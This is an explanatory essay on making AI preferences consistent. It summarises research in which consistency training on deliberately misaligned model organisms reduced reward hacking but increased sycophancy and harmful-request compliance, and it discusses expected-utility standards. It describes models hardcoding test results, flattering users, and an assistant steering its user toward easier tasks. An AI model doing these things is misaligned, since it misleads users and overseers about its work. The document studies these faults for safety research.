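Even if consistent preferences are better in principle, training for consistency could have harmful side effects. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately tune to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The two researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and induced four kinds of fault:

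- Reward hacking: the model games the measure of success, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment: tuning on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as risky financial advice, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer. The training examples for this contained only correct answers, to problems about greatest common divisors, but the model learned to agree with wrong ones too.
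- Spurious correlation: the model relies on an irrelevant clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Two were the bias-augmented and activation methods that Irpan and colleagues compared. The other five tune the model on new answers it writes. One keeps the most probable of three samples, and another uses a separate ranking model to choose among answers generated in three ways. A third keeps an answer only if the model also gives it in another format. In the fourth, the model revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it attaches a score to its own answer.

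The first column of results shows how often a fault became less common, across all the methods. The other two show the average change in how often the model misbehaved, in percentage points:

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Change, activation training | Change, bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
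| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced the first two faults but usually made sycophancy worse. Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods reduced sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani say the results differ because their own models' answers to neutral prompts were often already sycophantic, so training copied the sycophancy. Their example is puzzling, though, because a plain request to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 contains no opinion to agree with.

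A broader hypothesis is that training a model for agreement among its answers strengthens stable behaviour and weakens unstable behaviour. Majority voting shows how this could happen. If a model flatters the user in 70% of its answers, at least two of three independent samples will contain flattery 78% of the time. If it cheats in 30% of its answers, at least two of three will contain cheating only 22% of the time.

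In support of the hypothesis, Africa and Mani report that the sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. The answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model also differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this comparison is between two models, so it is only indirect evidence about how stable either behaviour is within one model.

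### What picking the best sample does

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect on misbehaviour depends on η(s), the probability that an answer with score s is a case of misbehaviour. If η rises with the score, keeping the best of k samples increases misbehaviour, and increases it more as k grows. If η falls with the score, selection reduces misbehaviour, and if η is flat, selection makes no difference.

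Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. The model is sycophantic in 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones, so the overall rate is 20%. With three samples, the chance that at least one has a high score is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. The rate among the selected answers is therefore:

(7/8 × 30%) + (1/8 × 10%) = 27.5%

With ten samples, the sycophancy rate is almost exactly 30%. If the two rates were reversed, picking the best of three would reduce sycophancy from 20% to 12.5%. The score can have these effects without measuring sycophancy, as long as it is correlated with it.

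This did not explain most of the results. Africa and Mani found that η usually varied by less than ten percentage points, even though misbehaviour changed a lot. In tests of reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B, generating a single answer worked about as well as choosing from many. With a single answer, the self-scoring method reduced reward hacking by 22 points.

They therefore tried tuning models on their own most probable answers, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average reductions were only 7.1 and 0.8 percentage points. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may come from training a model on its own outputs. Perhaps almost any further tuning partly undoes a fault that researchers have just trained into a model. If so, the benefit might be smaller for faults that arise naturally.

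The results for sycophancy were different. It fell by 0.7 points when models trained on their own unselected answers, but rose by 4.2 points with the method that keeps the most probable sample and by 7.8 points with the method that revises a draft. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to selection and scoring. But revising a draft involves no choice between samples, so the explanation must also include what the model does when asked to improve an answer. Using an ordinary reward model to pick the best samples produced the same pattern as the consistency methods, including the rise in sycophancy, so this side effect is not unique to training for consistency.

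### Base models and tuned models

Earlier tuning greatly changed how consistency training affected sycophancy, but had little effect on the other three faults. In the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the Instruct versions, which had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, sycophancy barely changed (−0.2 points). Africa and Mani attribute this difference to RLHF, but the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of Llama's tuning. They recommend dealing with sycophancy before training for consistency.

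They also advise developers to repeat safety tests after consistency training. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after the training, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The results may also depend on a model's size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that generate new answers eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, though each setting was run only once.

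None of these experiments trained a model to compare options consistently, so they are indirect evidence about preferences. But the same thing could happen with preferences. Suppose an LLM judge picks the longer of two summaries in 70% of its samples, regardless of which is better. Training it on majority votes would push it towards picking the longer one every time, so its judgments could get worse as its consistency scores rose. The contradictions that might have alerted a developer to the problem would also disappear.

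### Whether expected utility is the right standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal of making preferences consistent. They think AI developers rely too much on the idea that rational agents maximise expected utility. They deny that rationality requires this, and argue that for many utility functions, no practical amount of computation could produce choices that always satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The standard also excludes very little, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. And it doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, for example about how to value animals' lives or when to trade equality for efficiency.

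They also see advantages in leaving gaps in an assistant's preferences. If someone is undecided between two careers, an assistant with a complete ranking of careers might steer them towards the one it ranks higher. An assistant that doesn't rank the two would have no reason to.

Leaving gaps in an assistant's preferences can also make it safer. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for each easy task and 0.5 for each hard one, and tries to maximise its total. It can increase that total by persuading its user to ask for easier tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant rank outcomes only within a given sequence of tasks, and have no preference between one sequence and another. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems.

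One proposal is for developers to align each AI system with standards suited to its role instead of with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. An assistant, for example, would follow the norms of good assistance, even where these differ from what its user wants.

Andrews cites their paper as a challenge to his framework, but he already treats consistency as a complement to good values, which must come from human feedback and other training signals. *Incoherent Values?* similarly requires values to be reasonable as well as coherent.

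The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single context, so a utility function can represent their preferences there. Andrews tests consistency only within one role at a time. Both views imply that a model used to judge summaries should judge them all by one standard. The two sides differ more over tests like the one in *Utility Engineering*, where a model ranks outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid impact. A developer who agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has no reason to want a complete ranking of such outcomes.

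### Which answers may differ

Two answers contradict each other only if they concern the same choice. Someone caught in a money pump could deny having cyclic preferences by insisting that "A when I could have had B" is a different outcome from A. Gustafsson points out that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no choices would be inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

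This principle also helps with language models. "The first summary, listed as option A" and "the first summary, listed as option B" are the same outcome, because nobody has a reason to care about the label. "A plain explanation for a six-year-old" and "a plain explanation for a physicist" are different outcomes, so a model can prefer the plain version in one case and the technical version in the other. Applied to common changes in a prompt, the principle gives roughly these results:

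| What changes | Should the model's choice change? |
|---|---|
| Order or labels of the options | No |
| Equivalent wording of the question | No |
| The user's opinion on a factual question | Not unless it includes new evidence |
| The user's needs or priorities | Often |
| The role the model has been given | Often for preferences, rarely for facts |
| Relevant new information | Often |

Andrews doubts that a model's probabilities need to agree across roles. The doubt is reasonable if a role comes with different information, or if the user wants the model to play a character with mistaken beliefs. Otherwise, the chance of rain tomorrow is the same for a weather forecaster and a grocery shopper, and a model that gives different figures is wrong in at least one role. Preferences can vary more freely across roles, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare to the way people have different goals and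 obligations as parents and as workers.

Differences between users are harder still, because tailoring answers to the user can be either helpful or sycophantic. A model that recommends different films to two people may be taking account of their tastes. If it gives them opposite answers to a factual question because those are the answers they want, it is misleading at least one of them. Many moral and political questions fall in between, and people disagree about how far an assistant should adapt its answer to the user's values. A consistency penalty can't settle this, because a developer has to decide which prompts should get consistent answers before calculating it.

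Variation is harder to defend when nothing relevant has changed. If a model switches between moral rankings at random, two people who ask the same question for the same reason may get opposite verdicts. The model could avoid this without suppressing either ranking by telling both people which values lead to which verdict.
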